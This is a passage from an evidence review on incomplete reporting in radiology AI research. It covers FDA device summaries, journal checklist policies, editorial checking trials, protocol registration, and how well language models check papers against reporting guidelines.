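The evidence summaries that the FDA publishes when it clears a device rarely fill gaps left by the journal paper. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the summaries of 691 AI devices cleared up to July 2023, 77% of them in radiology.

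| Detail | Summaries that omit it |
|---|---|
| Study design | 323 (47%) |
| Sample size | 368 (53%) |
| Whether data collection was retrospective or prospective | 386 (56%) |
| Sensitivity | 525 (76%) |
| Number of sites | 564 (82%) |
| Patients' demographic characteristics | 660 (96%) |

Disclosure has improved in some respects and worsened in others. The share of summaries that reported an assessment of bias between groups such as men and women rose from 2.5% for devices cleared before 2021 to 19.3% for later devices. The share that reported a safety assessment fell from 36.8% to 13.4%. Only 39% of the devices had a peer-reviewed publication, so for most of them the summary may be the only public account of the test.

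*FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) examined 717 radiology devices authorised up to June 2024. The device summaries described testing with a human user for 56 of them (8%) and prospective testing for 33 (5%).

The companies outside the 8% did not necessarily break a rule, because many of these products manage or process images, and the duty to show that readers improve applies to certain kinds of detection software. Sivakumar and colleagues also warn that the summaries may leave out tests that took place. When a summary mentions no reader study, a hospital therefore cannot tell whether the company did one. Neither team counted how many summaries describe the readers' experience or the washout period, the details that would matter most to someone judging a reader study.

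### What journals ask for

Journals could require the details that the FDA's summaries omit, but few did in September 2023. *Meta-research on reporting guidelines for artificial intelligence* (2024) covers the instructions that 98 leading imaging journals gave authors that month. Five journals encouraged authors to use an AI-specific guideline, and three of those required a completed checklist. Seventy-five encouraged at least one general guideline, such as CONSORT or STARD, and 36 of those required a completed checklist.

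Only 16 of the journals published instructions for peer reviewers. One, *European Radiology*, mentioned CLAIM, mainly so that reviewers could check whether authors had supplied the checklist. A separate survey, *The endorsement of general and artificial intelligence reporting guidelines in radiological journals*, also found very little support for AI guidelines, and only two of 117 journals named CLAIM. Both counts predate CLAIM 2024 and STARD-AI, so they may have risen since.

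### Four causes of poor reporting

In March 2026, four Australian researchers offered an explanation for the gaps. White, Yaxley and colleagues (2026), in *Transparent reporting is central to reproducible radiological AI research*, argue that they have four connected causes:

- Researchers treat reporting as a last step in writing the manuscript, by which time they have lost some of the details.
- Journals and funders apply reporting standards inconsistently.
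- The AI guidelines are numerous, complex and overlapping, so authors interpret them differently.
- Data and code are often unavailable, or hard to use even when researchers have nominally shared them.

AuntMinnieEurope's *Perspective* describes several proposed remedies. Researchers should build the guidelines into their study designs. Journals and funders should require the guidelines rather than just endorse them. The groups that write guidelines should agree on shared principles. Researchers who cannot release their data should explain why and offer an alternative, such as a synthetic dataset.

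The first cause also applies to reader studies, but the fourth remedy, a synthetic dataset, suits them less well. Others might be able to use it to rerun the software, but not to check the readers' scores, because no radiologist in the study read the synthetic images. A spreadsheet of each reader's answers, like the one that would have helped Singh and colleagues, would allow that check without releasing any images.

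Overlap between guidelines is partly unavoidable. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology*, a September 2026 review, describes them as complementary rather than interchangeable because they cover different technologies and stages of research. A single list covering everything would be long, and *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* identifies the length of STARD-AI as a possible barrier to its use.

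### Requiring a completed checklist

The evidence on mandatory checklists is mixed. *Meta-research on reporting guidelines for artificial intelligence* cites work by Agha and colleagues on a surgical journal, where compliance with three general guidelines improved dramatically after the journal began to require completed checklists. *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* describes a study in which reporting improved somewhat after the STARD guideline appeared, most noticeably in journals that had adopted it. It also cites a systematic review of nine guidelines that reached no clear conclusion about journal endorsement.

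A more recent study, *EQUATOR reporting guideline use and editorial enforcement in four medical specialties* (Cisneros-Barrios, Hernández-Delgado and colleagues, 2026), found no significant correlation between how strictly 20 journals' instructions enforced reporting guidelines and how often their articles named one. It measured use as the number of articles that named a guideline, as a percentage of those for which one was advisable. The three journals in the strictest category had rates of 120%, 17% and 7%. The 120% arose because articles in *JAMA Ophthalmology* cited guidelines more often than the assessors thought necessary.

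That result is limited evidence against strict policies. The researchers read the journals' policies in October 2025, but the articles from 15 of the 20 journals dated from 2019, so some journals may have introduced their policies after publishing those articles. The count also missed any checklist that authors submitted without naming it in the article. Cisneros-Barrios and colleagues conclude that the worst arrangement is a requirement that nobody verifies, because authors learn that it is optional.

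### Having someone check

The best evidence for checking manuscripts against a reporting guideline is a small randomised trial at *BMJ Open*, which already required a completed CONSORT checklist. In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) randomised 24 manuscripts about clinical trials. Half went through ordinary peer review only. For the other half, a researcher who knew CONSORT well also checked eight core items and sent the authors specific requests, with examples of good wording.

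After revision, the checked manuscripts reported an average of 7.01 of the eight items adequately, compared with 5.68 for the others. Adjusted for how complete the manuscripts were at the start, the difference was 1.43 items (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58). All 24 manuscripts came with a completed checklist, but before peer review they reported fewer than five of the eight items on average.

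The trial was small, and six of the manuscripts were rejected before revision, so the investigators had to estimate their final scores. The check covered eight items, compared with 40 in STARD-AI, and took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript. At that rate, a journal that sent 200 AI papers a year to peer review would need about 290 hours, or more than seven working weeks.

Asking peer reviewers to check reporting doesn't seem to improve compliance, though it costs the journal nothing. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* presents two randomised trials in which journals asked reviewers to check whether manuscripts reported particular items. The published articles were not substantially more complete. Reviewers may be too busy, or may know the guidelines no better than authors do. In *A survey exploring biomedical editors' perceptions of editorial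 interventions*, the 24 editors who responded felt that checking adherence went beyond a peer reviewer's role. They rated using trained editors or administrative staff as potentially the most effective option, though moderately difficult to arrange.

Helping authors earlier has not yet been shown to work either. The GoodReports trial, described in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, gave some authors an article template with the guideline's items built in. Their manuscripts fully reported 57% of the items, compared with 50% in the control group (a difference of 7 points, confidence interval −5 to 18). But 93 of the 130 participants dropped out, so the trial could have missed a useful effect. It also tested help with writing, not with the earlier planning stage that White and colleagues have in mind.

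### Registering the protocol

Registration means placing a study's plan in a public record before the results are known, which makes later changes visible. For example, the registry entry for Warren and colleagues' breast screening study gave a different follow-up rule from the article. Registration does not ensure complete reporting, however. In the *BMJ Open* trial, 22 of the 24 manuscripts described registered trials, yet these manuscripts initially included fewer than five of eight items.

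Reader studies mostly lack registration and an accessible protocol, both of which are on Koçak and colleagues' list of missing items. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* quotes a research team that wants the FDA to require registration of prospective trials for moderate- and high-risk AI devices. Such a rule might not cover a reader study that uses archived scans, because its images already exist, although its readings are new.

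In a registered report, the journal reviews the methods before anyone knows the results and commits to publishing the study whatever they are. Tugba Akinci D'Antonoli, a radiologist at University Hospital Basel, recommended the format at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology's reproducibility problem is bigger than open access*. Registered reports are rare in radiology, so there is little evidence from the field on how well they work.

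### Checking with language models

Language models could make it easier to check papers against reporting checklists. In *CheckSupport*, Tripathi, Enwerem and colleagues (2026) built a tool that chooses a checklist and fills it in from the paper's text. It runs on an ordinary computer, so authors need not send an unpublished manuscript to an outside company. When tested on papers about AI in radiology published in 2025, it matched experts' choice of checklist category for 90% of papers and their answers on 88% of items, taking an average of 12.5 seconds per paper.

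A tool with 88% overall accuracy can still miss many of a paper's omissions, which are the errors that matter most. If a paper omits 12 of 40 items, a tool that marked every item as present would be 70% accurate without finding a single omission. A tool with 88% accuracy would make about five mistakes, and if all of them were omitted items marked as present, it would miss five of the 12. Tripathi and colleagues don't give separate figures for present and missing items.

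He, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT*, scored language models separately on items that papers had reported properly and items they had failed to report. Methodologists judged 150 published trials on 37 CONSORT items, and 16 models then made the same judgements. The researchers used the F1 score, which combines the share of omissions that a model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. The leading models scored almost 0.89 on properly reported items, but the best score on unreported items was 0.385. A model would get that score if, for example, it found 326 of the 847 omissions and raised 521 false warnings.

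The model's most common mistake was to label a missing item "not applicable". For example, when a paper did not mention any change to the trial's methods, the model tended to choose that label, whereas the methodologists counted the item as omitted. A model that made this mistake with a reader study would not flag a paper for failing to mention a washout period.

Results on other guidelines vary.

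| Test | Result | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| CONSORT-AI, 41 trials | Best model agreed with published ratings on 86.5% of items | Average agreement across six models was 48.8% on the criteria for including input data |
| CONSORT, 150 trials | Best kappa 0.28 | Models missed most omissions |
| Checklists for AI papers in radiology | 88% of items correct | No separate figure for missing items |

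The first row comes from Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*. Their own ratings of the same trials agreed only moderately with the published ones (kappa 0.65), so part of the models' apparent error reflects disagreement between people. *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (2025) and *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) tested models on systematic reviews and observational studies, and both recommend using models to assist a human checker.

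These figures probably understate what current software can do, because Luo and colleagues ran their tests in April 2024 and He and colleagues used models released in 2025 or earlier. The prompts also matter. He and colleagues gave the models no worked examples, and telling the models to count an item as unreported if the paper doesn't mention it might prevent the most common mistake.

For reader studies, the checklist questions may limit these tools more than the models do. Software that fills in CLAIM does not check for anything CLAIM leaves out. CheckSupport accepts users' own checklists, so an editor could give it the sixteen questions applied to the two 2026 papers, then check by hand every item it marked as missing or not applicable. Nobody has yet published a test of any tool on questions like these.

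### Do checklists reward form over sound design?

Critics object that reporting checklists improve how papers are written but not how the research is designed. Cisneros-Barrios and colleagues cite this argument and suggest that authors may see checklists as paperwork. The neck artery paper supports the objection, since it openly disclosed its weaknesses but still had them.

Checklists may even do some harm if editors spend time on forms that they could have spent on the choice of readers and cases.

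Defenders of reporting standards can reply that nobody can judge a design that a paper does not describe. Some evidence also links complete reporting to good research. In the *BMJ Open* trial, manuscripts that editors later rejected adequately reported an average of 2.68 of the eight items at submission, compared with 5.23 for those that went to revision. *Critical appraisal of methodological quality and completeness of reporting* found that, among 432 systematic reviews in Chinese social science, those with fuller reporting also had better methods.

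Neither finding shows that filling in a checklist improves a study. Careful researchers probably do better work and also describe it better, and the second finding comes from a distant field. The critics are right about any checklist that authors first open after finishing the manuscript, because by then the checklist can only change the wording.
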